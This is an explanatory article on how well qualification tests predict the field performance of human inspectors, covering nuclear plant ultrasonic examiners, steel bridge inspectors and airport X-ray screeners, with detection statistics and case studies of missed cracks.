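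They are right that one failure proves little, but it is some evidence. Suppose 3% of qualified inspectors have a POD of 50% and the rest have a POD of 80%. After one failed attempt on the 8-of-10 test, the chance that an inspector is in the weak group rises from 3% to about 8%, and after three failures in a row it reaches about 44%. A plant would have little reason to repeat an inspector's earlier work after one failure, but quite good reason after three.

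A pass is more informative than a fail because the designers chose to make the test hard for poor inspectors to pass and accepted that some good ones would fail. An inspector with a POD of 80% is about 12 times as likely to pass as one with a POD of 50%, while the weaker inspector is about three times as likely to fail as the stronger one.

Inspectors may still have lost some skill. If the 66% prediction is right, the chance of a result as low as 57% is only about one in thirty. A fall of about three percentage points in average POD would explain the gap. But the prediction is based on only 65 newcomers and could easily be several points off. A test of this length usually detects a severe loss of skill but often misses a slight one. EPRI proposed yearly practice or training as an alternative to stricter requalification, which would make sense if small losses of skill are the main concern.

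### Test scores and field results in steam generators

All these calculations concern performance in a test room. One study, presented by D.H. Harris at a 1996 workshop, directly compared test-room performance with performance in the field. EPRI's 2008 review summarizes the results.

Steam generators in nuclear plants contain thousands of thin tubes, and inspectors pass a coil through each tube to look for cracks. The coil creates electric currents in the metal, cracks disturb those currents, and analysts read the recorded signals. The study used 818 tubes with 1,363 reportable signs of stress corrosion cracking where the tubes pass through their supports. Fourteen qualified analysts examined the data independently, twelve under test conditions and two under field conditions.

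Harris sorted the signals into seven groups by voltage and calculated each group's average detection rate in the test and in the field. The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.999. EPRI reports that the field rates were lower by an average of 0.008 percentage points, a difference so small that the figure may be a misprint for 0.8. Either way, the analysts did about as well in the field as in the test. Signal strength affected detection far more than the setting did, and detection reached 90% only for signals of at least one volt.

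The correlation of 0.999 is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares seven pairs of averages, and strong signals are easier to find than weak ones under any conditions. If each field average had been exactly 20 percentage points below the one it was paired with, the correlation would have been 1. The small difference between the averages is better evidence that performance carried over, but it depends on only two people in the field.

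The study also cannot show whether a person's test score predicts their field performance, because nobody took part in both the test and the field work. The analysts read recorded signals, so their field conditions may have been closer to the test than those of an ultrasonic examiner who moves a probe by hand around a hot, cramped pipe. EPRI called the study limited and recommended larger ones aimed at predicting field performance from test results.

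### Cracks that qualified inspections missed

The NRC began a research programme on human factors in 2016 because inspectors kept missing flaws despite the blind tests. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) reviews the incidents and brings together the programme's results. In the foreword, Cumblidge writes that the NRC and the industry have confidence in qualified procedures, equipment and people under ideal conditions, but that field conditions are often not ideal.

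At the Palisades plant, a leak in November 2018 exposed a crack in a tube that passes through the reactor vessel head. Analysts had missed the crack in eight inspections over 11 years, although it was visible in the recorded data and the procedure was qualified to reveal it. Their training had concentrated on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, so they mistook the signal from the inside for a harmless effect of the tube's shape. They also compared each set of data only with the previous set, which hid the crack's growth. Nobody reviewed the data independently.

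Bad luck is unlikely to explain eight misses in a row. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of finding the crack, all eight would miss it only once in 256 times. The real odds are uncertain because the crack was smaller in the early years, but the analysts clearly shared an assumption and passed it on. The binomial formula treats each miss as independent, but in the field one wrong assumption can make a whole team miss the same crack year after year.

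Analysts at the Shearon Harris plant missed a 0.26-inch indication in 2012, and reviewers found it in the data in May 2013. In the plant's own analysis, the company concluded that the signal was difficult and that it could have done little to prevent the miss. NRC inspectors pointed out that the analysts had worked long hours in a cramped, noisy room, and that a second reader might have caught the indication.

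At North Anna Unit 1, manual examiners missed five large cracks in a weld between dissimilar metals. A leak revealed the cracks while workers were machining the weld's surface for a repair. The weld had a taper that PDI's specimens did not include, so the plant had qualified the examination on its own mock-ups, in an open test rather than a blind one. In other research, the NRC has noted that open tests tend to give more optimistic results than blind tests or field work. Later modelling indicated that the probes sent sound into the pipe's inner surface at 30 degrees instead of the 40 degrees in the procedure, which limited their ability to detect the cracks.

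Sanquist and colleagues state that in every notable failure the equipment and procedures could physically detect the flaws. That fits Palisades and Shearon Harris but is hard to reconcile with their own account of North Anna, where the examiners may have missed the cracks because they had the wrong probes and because no blind test had covered that shape of weld. Better working conditions would not have fixed either problem.

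An excellent score in a blind test does not protect against errors made before the examiner reaches the weld, because the test organisers choose the specimen and its procedure. At the Ginna plant, staff had entered the wrong type of steel in the inspection list, so the examiner correctly carried out a procedure meant for a different weld.

### What examiners say about field work

The NRC's researchers interviewed 37 examiners at Levels 2 and 3, who agreed that the most important task at the weld was to check that conditions matched the plan. They often found a weld with a different shape or surface from the one in their paperwork, or an obstruction that nobody had mentioned. They were less concerned about the skills that a blind test mainly measures, moving the probe and reading the signals, which they regarded as under their own control.

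The examiners also described heat, noise, radiation limits, awkward access and pressure to finish on time. Plants concentrate their inspections in spring and autumn, so examiners are overstretched then and short of work the rest of the year. That schedule may also cause skills to fade, since the Air Force found that regular inspectors detected more flaws than people who filled in occasionally.

Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, found no earlier human-factors research on how analysts interpret the recorded data from encoded inspections. They interviewed seven specialists with 10 to 38 years of experience and drew on studies of radiologists, who also search images for faint abnormalities. In a 1959 study, experienced radiologists missed 30% of abnormal chest X-rays and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of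 the time. More recent work puts errors at 3.5% to 4% of all imaging studies, but that rate is not comparable with the 30% because it is a share of all images, including normal ones.

Sanquist and Harrison recommend that two analysts read the data without seeing each other's conclusions, as one inspection company already does. If each finds 80% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they will find 96%. If the team acts on a report from either analyst, false calls will also rise, from 5% to almost 10%. The gain would be smaller at a plant like Palisades, where a second analyst with the same training might have made the same mistake. Comparing the data with all earlier inspections, as some analysts do, addresses that problem more directly.

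Other recommendations include a quiet room for analysis, proper breaks and starting again after an interruption. Most of the support for them comes from radiology and other industries. Sanquist and colleagues cite only one study of decision aids in non-destructive testing, from 1992, which suggested that a simple checklist helped examiners detect faint flaws. EPRI's *Human Factors in Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* describes simulators as a promising way to prepare people for field conditions.

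The programme has identified plausible causes of failure, but it has not measured how much they lower POD. Investigators study inspections that went wrong and have no comparable records of successful ones carried out by tired people in noisy rooms. The interviews show what examiners find difficult, which may differ from what makes them miss cracks. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same examiners on planted flaws in a test room and then under realistic field conditions. The NRC's projects from 2016 to 2021 consisted of literature reviews, task analyses and interviews, so this comparison has yet to be done.

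## Bridge inspectors: training and experience without a performance test

People qualify to lead US highway bridge inspections through training, experience and a passing score at the end of a course. Federal rules don't require them to prove that they can find defects, whereas ultrasonic examiners at US nuclear plants must find planted flaws before they inspect anything. Few researchers have measured how many cracks these team leaders find once they qualify.

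### What the federal rules require

The National Bridge Inspection Standards are the federal rules for inspecting highway bridges, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) revised them in 2022. *Qualifications of personnel*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the program manager, who runs an agency's inspections, to be a registered professional engineer or have ten years of bridge inspection experience. Managers must also complete an approved course, score at least 70% on its final assessment and take 18 hours of refresher training every five years. The minimum score does not apply to those who completed an approved course under the earlier rules.

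TxDOT's *Federal Requirements* lists several ways for inspectors in Texas to qualify as a team leader, the person in charge at the bridge. Anyone with the program manager's qualifications may lead a team. A licensed engineer may also lead one after six months of bridge inspection experience and a score of 70% on the course. Under the earlier rules an engineer needed only to complete the course, according to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the Review of Metric 3*, and someone without a licence could qualify by completing the course and having five years of experience.

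The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a "nationally certified bridge inspector" as a person who meets the team leader requirements. There is no separate certification examination. The 2022 rule, *National Bridge Inspection Standards*, requires inspection organisations to keep a registry of these inspectors.

The rules are stricter for steel members under tension whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge. Inspectors must examine these members hands-on, and the team leader needs additional training. Existing managers and team leaders had until June 2024 to meet the new requirements, according to FHWA (2023).

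Under the rules, inspectors qualify through years of experience, hours of training and a course score, without having to show that they can find a crack in a girder. States can require more, and by 2001 at least one made its team leaders pass a field proficiency test.

### Thirty inspectors on a mock bridge

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) tested inspectors who had the required training on a mock bridge at Purdue University in Indiana, for *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*. A frame with two 40-foot spans held short girder sections about 25 feet above the ground. Inspectors worked from a man-lift that bounced as they moved. A wooden deck cast shade like a real bridge deck, and wooden braces got in the way.

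The researchers grew most of the cracks by loading the steel repeatedly until it fatigued. They cut the ones at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. The cracks were half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. Inspectors knew that any specimen could have one crack, several or none. They signed an agreement not to discuss the course with other inspectors.

The first 11 participants also inspected the bridge from the ground, as they would in a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks on average. Some cracks were impossible to see from there. The same participants found 11% of the cracks on weathering steel, which protects itself with a layer of rust, and six of them found none. Rust had spread over these cracks, whereas traffic on a real bridge would have kept the crack surfaces fresh. The researchers dropped both parts of the test.

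The main results come from hands-on inspections of painted steel, in which 30 inspectors each checked 147 specimens containing a total of 70 cracks. On average, they took just over four hours and found 46 cracks (65%). The best inspector found 60 (86%) and the worst found 22 (31%).

Luck cannot explain a spread that wide. If every inspector had the same 65% chance of finding each crack, nearly all would have found between 38 and 54 cracks.

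Longer cracks were easier to find. Inspectors found 46% of cracks up to an inch long and 91% of those over five inches. The fitted curve reached a 50% probability of detection (POD) at 1 inch and 90% at 5½ inches. Three inspectors did no better on long cracks than on short ones, and excluding them lowers the 90% length to 4½ inches. No crack in the test was quite as long as 5½ inches, and the results were too scattered for the researchers to calculate a 95% confidence limit.

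The 1-inch figure probably overstates how well inspectors find short fatigue cracks. Of the 24 cracks in the shortest group, 17 were at rivet holes, where cracks were easier to find. Of the 30 inspectors, 23 found the smallest crack, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole, but all 30 missed a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with a wire, so these may also have looked different from natural ones.

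Inspectors made between 14 and 268 false calls each, averaging 90. Going by the averages, about two in three reported cracks were not real. False calls include "possible" cracks that inspectors wanted to check with another method, which is reasonable but still costs money. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks, so a greater willingness to report does not explain why some inspectors did better than others.

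Detection on real bridges could be higher or lower than in this test. The inspectors knew they were being tested and that there were cracks to find, and there was about one crack for every two specimens, far more than an inspector would normally encounter. But some cracks became harder to see as the specimens aged outdoors. The national average may also differ, because more than half the inspectors worked for the Indiana or Illinois transportation departments.

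### Experience, training and time

The researchers recorded each inspector's background and the conditions on the day, then looked for links with detection.

| Factor | Link with detection on painted steel |
|---|---|
| Crack length | About 16 percentage points higher per extra inch |
| Crack type | About 16 points higher at rivet holes than for the other two types |
| Time spent inspecting | About 4 points higher per extra hour |
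| Years of experience | About 0.2 points lower per extra year |
| Number of training courses | Slightly higher with more courses |
| Air temperature | Slightly higher on warmer days |
| Date of the inspection | About 8 points lower at the end of the study than at the start |

On these figures, an inspector with 20 more years of experience would find about 4% fewer of the cracks. The study had only 30 participants, so this small difference may be due to chance. But the study doesn't support the idea that long experience makes someone good at finding cracks, and EPRI found no benefit from experience among ultrasonic examiners either. One likely reason is that most of the bridge inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks, so their years on the job had given them little practice at recognising one.

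The link with training is more encouraging, though inspectors who attend more courses may already be more motivated. Inspectors who used a tape measure made fewer false calls. Inspectors made more false calls if they worked for private firms, inspected on windier days or had taken a course on rating individual bridge elements. The researchers tested many factors, so some of these links may be coincidences.

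The journal article on the study, *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, reports that temperature, inspection time, experience and training were all significantly correlated with detection. However, in the related dissertation, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell found that personal characteristics and conditions explained only a small part of the variation, so an employer could not have picked out the best inspectors from their CVs. Campbell's main recommendation was to make inspectors qualify by their performance.

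### The 2001 benchmark and the gusset plates

An earlier FHWA study, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), suggested that close-up inspections miss many defects. In one task, 42 state inspectors had up to three hours and a lift to examine about a fifth of the structure under the deck of a disused bridge. The researchers had planted a crack indication at a small weld and removed the head of a rivet. Three inspectors found the crack indication, and two noticed that the rivet head was missing.

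One planted crack is too few to estimate any inspector's probability of detection (POD), but the inspectors' other findings help explain the result. All 42 reported failing paint, and 98% reported corrosion. When asked beforehand what they expected to find, 79% said corrosion and only 24% said cracks in small welds. Fewer than half used a flashlight, although the light was poor. They took 75 minutes on average, so most had plenty of time left.

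Inspectors also disagree about damage that is easy to see. In a later study, 14 inspectors rated corrosion on 72 gusset plates, the steel plates that join the members of a truss. Fourteen plates were in the worst of four condition states. A third of the inspectors put no plates in that category, and the rest put between 2 and 22 in it. An inspector who reported 22 must have rated at least eight plates too severely, and one who reported 14 could still have chosen the wrong plates.

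### A proposed test for bridge inspectors

Campbell and colleagues recommended that inspectors pass a practical test after their training, and outlined four ways to set the pass mark:

- Candidates must find a fixed share of all cracks, such as 70%.
- The share rises with length, for example from 50% of cracks under an inch to 80% of those over three inches.
- The share depends on how dangerous each type of crack is.
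- Candidates are rated on both detection and false calls.

The first option is the simplest, but it counts harmless and dangerous cracks equally. It would also fail the average participant, who found 65%. But luck would matter less on a course with 70 cracks than in the short nuclear tests, and an inspector with a POD of 80% would fail only about 2% of the time. Only the fourth option penalises someone who reports hundreds of nonexistent cracks.

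In October 2021, Robert Connor of Purdue and Glenn Washer of the University of Missouri proposed a project to develop such a test. Their plan, which also cites the gusset-plate results, is attached to the *Quarterly Progress Report* (2021) of the Transportation Pooled Fund Program, through which states share the cost of research. The test would cover corrosion, impact damage, failing paint and missing fasteners as well as cracks. Candidates might use ultrasound, dye or magnetic particles in addition to inspecting by eye. After a few inspectors had tried the test, the researchers would choose a scoring method and a pass mark.

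Connor and Washer thought not every inspector would need to take the test. They suggested that small teams of highly qualified people, held to a rather high pass mark, inspect the most critical bridges. Inspectors who only looked at common short bridges with several girders could be exempt. This would keep costs down and put the best inspectors where a missed crack could do the most harm. But states would still know little about the skill of the other inspectors.

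The proposal seems to have stalled. According to the Transportation Pooled Fund Program, the researchers were still waiting for comments on the scope at the end of 2021 before preparing a budget. The programme's *Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March does not mention performance testing. The project page, *Center for the Aging Infrastructure*, updated in August 2026, lists no final report on the test, although it describes Purdue's collection of bridge parts as useful for testing inspectors' performance.

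Purdue has been seeking federal approval for a training course on critical steel members. FHWA can approve alternatives to the standard courses (Hartmann, 2024, *Alternate Bridge Inspection Training Courses*). In the 2026 report, the researchers called the process "very cumbersome" but expected approval within months.

### The missed crack at Memphis

On 11 May 2021, inspectors found a partial fracture in the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis. It was in a box-shaped steel tie that holds together one of the bridge's two arches, according to the official forensic report, *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021), by the engineering firm Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reported that two sides of the box had separated and a third had cracked about halfway across.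 The bridge stayed closed until August, and *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge* (Tudor, 2022) put the cost at $10 million.

WJE traced the fracture to a bad weld made when the bridge was fabricated in the late 1960s, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022). Inspectors tested the welds with ultrasound in 1982 but missed the problem. The first crack then formed inside the box, where a normal visual inspection could not have revealed it (KUAF, 2021), so searching more carefully would not have helped at that stage.

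The later misses are harder to excuse, because photographs show the crack on the outside of the tie as early as 2016, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*. One inspector missed it in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and another missed it in 2018. A drone also filmed the damage during a May 2019 inspection by Michael Baker International, but nobody acted on the video. When Campbell tried drones on the Purdue specimens, inspectors still varied widely in how many cracks they found, so drone images still need a skilled person to examine them.

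The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT) at first blamed the inspector who had missed the crack four times. In May 2021, it said that he had failed to carry out his responsibilities correctly, and it dismissed him after 15 years there. State procedures required him to get within arm's length of the tie, but he said it was unsafe to move the inspection vehicle's boom along the outside of it. His supervisor replied that moving the boom there was standard practice.

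If he never got close enough, the misses are weak evidence of how well he could recognise cracks, but they do show that he did not follow the procedure, and his managers should have noticed. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, they had received complaints about him and not dealt with them properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the department had not enforced its own rule on rotating inspectors. The department's internal investigation also described a culture in which team members could not question their leader, so a colleague who had doubts might have kept quiet.

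FHWA reviewed the programme at the department's request and made 18 recommendations, including better quality control and inspection procedures. It found that the state's manual required no specialised qualifications for inspectors, according to WREG, and it recommended a more qualified programme manager. Two senior engineers who oversaw the work retired the day before the department released the reports.

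Poor supervision is the best-supported explanation for why the crack went unreported for so long, but poor skill may have contributed. Nobody had tested either inspector on planted cracks, and the second inspector missed the crack in 2018, so sending someone else was not enough. A test like Purdue's could have shown whether they could find a crack from a lift, but not whether they would take the lift to the right place when no examiner was watching.

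## Airport screeners: written, image-based and on-the-job tests

Airports can test X-ray screeners during ordinary shifts by adding the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. European screeners also take formal tests of knowledge, image reading and practical skill before they start work. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people perform on a written test, on a realistic test and on the job, which is rarely possible in other inspection work. They have made some of these comparisons but have done little research on the practical test.

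### The certification rules

The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920*, rewrote the part on certification with effect from 1 January 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* left that part unchanged.

| What the test covers | First certification | Recertification |
|---|---|---|
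| Knowledge | Theory test or panel interview | Theory test or panel interview |
| Practical skill | Practical test | Practical test or an evaluation of performance at work |
| X-ray images (X-ray operators only) | Standardised image test | Standardised image test |

The European Commission's consolidated rules (2023) require X-ray operators to recertify at least every three years. Those who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their authorisation to screen.

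The published rules set no pass mark and no minimum number of questions or images. The image test must contain enough images of varying difficulty to cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. Each member state standardises its own process and may use an interview instead of a written test, but it must recognise skills that a screener acquired in another member state.

A training institute that certifies screeners for the authorities must be independent of the companies that employ them and the instructors who trained them. The rules on independence are looser for the parts of certification that most resemble the job. An instructor may run the practical test if the authority approves the procedure and evaluates the results, and someone other than the authority may evaluate screeners' performance at work.

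Before 2026, the European Commission regulation named only the image test and, at recertification, an evaluation of performance at work. Some countries already used theory tests under their own rules. Britain's version of the regulation still named no theory test in September 2025. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which brings together national aviation authorities, planned new guidance on practical and theoretical tests, which may provide more detail (*Training Task Force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities*, 2026).

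### A pilot of the multiple-choice paper

Hardmeier, Muller and Schwaninger (2014), in *Certification of airport security officers using multiple-choice tests*, tested 188 questions from several EU countries on 183 screeners. The questions covered regulations, security procedures and similar knowledge. The researchers concluded that question writers must follow established guidelines and need expertise in both testing and aviation security.

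They also compared three ways of scoring the answers. The scoring method substantially affected how hard the test was, how reliable it was and how well each question separated strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose a question lists four statements and asks which are true. A candidate who judges three correctly gets nothing under an all-or-nothing rule but three quarters of a mark under partial credit. With a fixed pass mark, the scoring rule could therefore determine whether a candidate passes.

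The study's abstract reports no reliability figures and no correlation between written test scores and skill at reading X-ray images. The pilot is useful evidence on how to write and score a knowledge test, but it does not establish whether people who score well on such a test find more weapons.

### How an image test works

The X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures how well people pick out a weapon in a cluttered bag. In a 2006 paper, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger described its design and use in hiring. The test includes only guns and knives as weapons, because applicants with no training know what these look like, and it uses black-and-white images so that experienced screeners cannot rely on the colours of their usual displays.

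The designers varied three things that make a weapon harder to see: its angle, how much other objects overlap it, and how cluttered the bag is. Each of eight guns and eight knives appears in every combination of an easy and a difficult level of these factors, which makes 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 images. Each bag also appears without a weapon, for a total of 256 images. Candidates see each image for four seconds, about as long as a screener has at a busy checkpoint, then judge the bag safe or unsafe and rate how sure they are.

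A hit is an unsafe verdict on a bag with a weapon, and a false alarm is the same verdict on a harmless bag. The researchers combined the two rates into a single measure called A′ (pronounced "A prime"). When the hit rate H is at least as high as the false-alarm rate F, the standard formula is:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A perfect candidate has an A′ of 1. Someone who rejects 95% of bags regardless of their contents scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A candidate with 80% hits and 5% false alarms scores 0.93, while one with 90% hits and 40% false alarms scores only 0.85, despite finding more weapons. An airport with plenty of staff to search bags might prefer the second candidate, since A′ doesn't reflect how much worse it is to miss a bomb than to open a harmless suitcase.

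The same researchers used a second image test, the Prohibited Items Test, to measure whether screeners know which items are prohibited and what they look like in an X-ray. It has 160 colour images, half with prohibited items such as explosives, chemicals and sharp objects. Candidates have up to ten seconds for each image. The items are shown from easy angles, so a screener who misses one probably doesn't recognise it or doesn't know it is prohibited.

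Both tests were highly reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items in a test rank the candidates, was between 0.87 and 0.97. CASRA, the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich, also claims an alpha above 0.85 for its commercial test for official certification, the *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* (2019). CASRA tries out its images beforehand. Schwaninger has pointed out that a test developer also needs results from a large and representative group of screeners to interpret individual scores.

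Adrian Schwaninger, who is affiliated with CASRA, co-wrote the multiple-choice pilot, the 2006 paper and the main studies of on-the-job tests, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### Written and image scores for the same people

The 2006 paper includes a comparison that the multiple-choice pilot lacked. One group of 453 screeners took image tests and a multiple-choice questionnaire on their airport's safety and security regulations. Hardmeier and colleagues also had on-the-job results from threat image projection, software that adds images of threats to X-rays of real bags.

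| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Object Recognition Test and Prohibited Items Test | 0.61 |
| Questionnaire and Object Recognition Test | 0.27 |
| Questionnaire and Prohibited Items Test | 0.26 |
| Object Recognition Test and on-the-job detection | 0.41 |
| Prohibited Items Test and on-the-job detection | 0.54 |
| Questionnaire and on-the-job detection | Not reported |

A correlation of 0.27 means that the questionnaire accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores on the Object Recognition Test. An airport that chose screeners by their knowledge of airport regulations would get people who were only slightly better than average at spotting weapons. The researchers saw the low correlation as a good sign because they wanted the image tests to measure something other than that knowledge.

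The questionnaire may still be useful because screeners must also follow the airport's security procedures, for example after finding a bomb, and neither image test covers those. The paper does not report the questionnaire's reliability, and low reliability may partly explain the low correlation.

The image tests are better supported as predictors of work, but the figures are imprecise. The on-the-job data for the Object Recognition Test came from 86 screeners over 17 months. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The on-the-job measure also consists of finding threats in X-ray images, which gives image tests an advantage over a questionnaire. The correlation in the last row of the table would settle whether the written test predicts work, and the researchers had the data to calculate it for at least some of the screeners.

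### Hiring with an image test

The researchers also studied whether using the Object Recognition Test in hiring gives an airport better screeners. They compared 101 people hired with the test against the 453 hired without it. Both groups had passed a colour-vision test, an English test and an interview. After about a year, the people hired with the test did significantly better on the Prohibited Items Test than their longer-serving colleagues.

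However, the new recruits were also younger and less experienced, with an average age of 35 and about a year's experience, compared with 49 and almost ten years for the others. Judging by the published test statistic, the difference between the groups accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores. This fell to 7% after the researchers adjusted for age and experience. They did not adjust for sex, although 70% of the new recruits were men, compared with 31% of the other group. They also did not assign applicants to the two hiring methods at random, so differences in training or recruitment could explain part of the remaining difference.

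The outcome was also measured with an image test, and people who do well on one image test tend to do well on another. A comparison of on-the-job detection would have been more convincing, but the researchers had started one and had no results yet.

Image tests may also need revision as equipment changes. Newer 3D scanners let a screener rotate the image of a bag and view it in slices, and CASRA (2020) asked whether screeners need the same visual abilities to use them. The Object Recognition Test relies heavily on awkward angles and overlapping objects, and rotating the image should reduce both difficulties.

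### Threat images inserted at work

The idea of testing people with artificial signals during their work is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. At an airport checkpoint, threat image projection works as follows:

1. The screener logs in with a personal identifier, so the software can attach each response to the right person.
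2. The software chooses a bag and inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a knife, at a random position in the bag's X-ray. It gives no warning.
3. The screener studies the combined image and either presses a button to report a threat or lets the bag through.
4. A message appears if the screener has found the inserted image, missed it, or reported a threat when there was no inserted image. After a hit or a miss, the inserted image appears with the message.
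5. After a hit, the screener looks at the same bag again without the inserted image. If the screener reported a threat and the software had inserted none, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosive.
6. The software adds the result to the screener's record, which the European Commission requires it to be able to keep for at least 12 months.

Airports usually insert images into 1% to 4% of bags and often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. Screeners who score below a set threshold must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

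Projection also changes the performance it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener might never see a real bomb in an entire career. Inserted images make threats appear more often, and the feedback may help screeners stay motivated. The hit rate therefore measures how well screeners work with projection running, and they might do worse if the airport turned it off.

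Screeners of checked baggage often sit in a separate room where they can't see the luggage, so the software can instead show them a complete X-ray of a bag that does not exist. The airport can check these images beforehand and discard unrealistic ones. It can also include harmless bags and count false alarms, which is not possible with cabin baggage.

### How many projections a fair score needs

An early study suggested that threat image projection scores for cabin baggage were too erratic for judging individual screeners. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) compared 333 screeners' hit rates on odd and even days over seven months. The two sets should have matched closely if the scores reflected lasting differences between screeners, but the correlation was only 0.33. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was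 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months.

The cabin-baggage images were too easy. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, perhaps because the screeners had already worked with the same images for several weeks. The checked-baggage library used 64 bombs, each in eight bags of different difficulty, and produced lower hit rates and larger differences between people.

In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues published a much larger study of cabin baggage, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. For each half-year, they randomly split each screener's results into two equal groups and correlated the two hit rates across all screeners. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

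Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and it rises as each person sees more images. The Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport's results well, predicts by how much:

r₂ = kr₁ / [1 + (k − 1)r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. On average, screeners at this airport needed 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7. A reliability of 0.8 requires a k of about 1.7, or 214 projections, and 0.9 requires a k of nearly 3.9, or 481 projections.

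According to Buser and colleagues, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job or training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The number of projections needed roughly doubled over the four years:

| Reliability | Projections needed, first half-year | Screeners who had too few | Projections needed, last half-year | Screeners who had too few |
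|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

By the end, most screeners had too few projections even for a first indication, partly because more screeners were spending time on work or equipment outside the study. An airport that sent people for retraining based on those scores would have been relying on weaker data than the researchers recommend.

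The main reason was that the average hit rate had risen to about 90% or more, which left little room for good screeners to score above average ones. Measurement error fell. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. Each of the airport's two libraries had about 1,000 images, showing roughly 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener with the average of 345 projections every six months would have been shown each object about 1.4 times a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

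A reliability figure also doesn't give the margin of error in a person's score. Suppose a screener's true hit rate is 80% and all images are equally hard. Over 125 projections, the score would fall between about 73% and 87% in 95% of cases. At this airport, where the software added a threat to 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to check around 4,300 bags to get 125 results.

### What the scores miss

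A screener can get a high hit rate by reporting almost everything. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, cabin screeners raised the alarm on 0% to 19% of bags without an inserted image. The software can't be used to count how many of those alarms were mistakes, because the bag may really have contained a knife or, more often, a large bottle of liquid. An airport can therefore calculate A′ properly for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, where a cautious screener and a perceptive one can have the same score.

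Some inserted images are easy to recognise as artificial. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research at an international airport where screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners may score well on these images by noticing the software's mistakes, which would not help them detect a real gun.

Buser and colleagues used covert tests to find out whether the scores carry over to real objects. In these tests, people working for the airport tried to get guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items past the screeners. The researchers matched about 1,200 tests with the screeners' projection records. Screeners found the item in 79% of tests. Those with a projection hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding it, after adjustment for factors such as the type of item, the equipment and the difficulty of the test. This is equivalent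 to a rise in the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

This is good evidence that projection scores reflect real skill, though the effect is modest. Test difficulty mattered much more, with the odds of success about 88% lower on the hardest tests than on the easiest. Because the researchers averaged projection scores from six months before and six months after each covert test, the result shows an association but not whether the scores predict later performance. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

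The average screener in the analysis had only two or three covert tests, too few to judge an individual. Luck affects such a small sample even more than it affects a ten-flaw blind test with a binomial pass mark. Projection provides hundreds of results for each person, but detecting inserted images is easier than the real task. Hit rates were higher on inserted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of inserted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

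### A periodic examination and an ordinary shift

The certification test and threat image projection measure different aspects of the same job. In the Object Recognition Test, half the bags contain a weapon, everyone sees the same images and candidates know that every answer counts. This makes it fair to compare candidates, but they have to concentrate only for a short time. Projection tests screeners on the job, including on busy mornings and at the end of long shifts, with threats in perhaps one bag in 35. Screeners know that the airport uses projection, but not which bags will contain a projected threat.

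Threat image projection can test screeners only on the threats in its library, so the scores are a poor guide to who would notice a new bomb that looks unlike any of them. They also don't measure how well screeners search bags by hand or pat down passengers. They therefore can't be the whole evaluation at recertification, which must cover all of a screener's duties.

Frequent inserted threats can also lead screeners to assume that a bag is safe when they report a threat and the software indicates that it inserted none. This is the only case in which the weapon could be real. Buser and colleagues recommend regular covert tests partly so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

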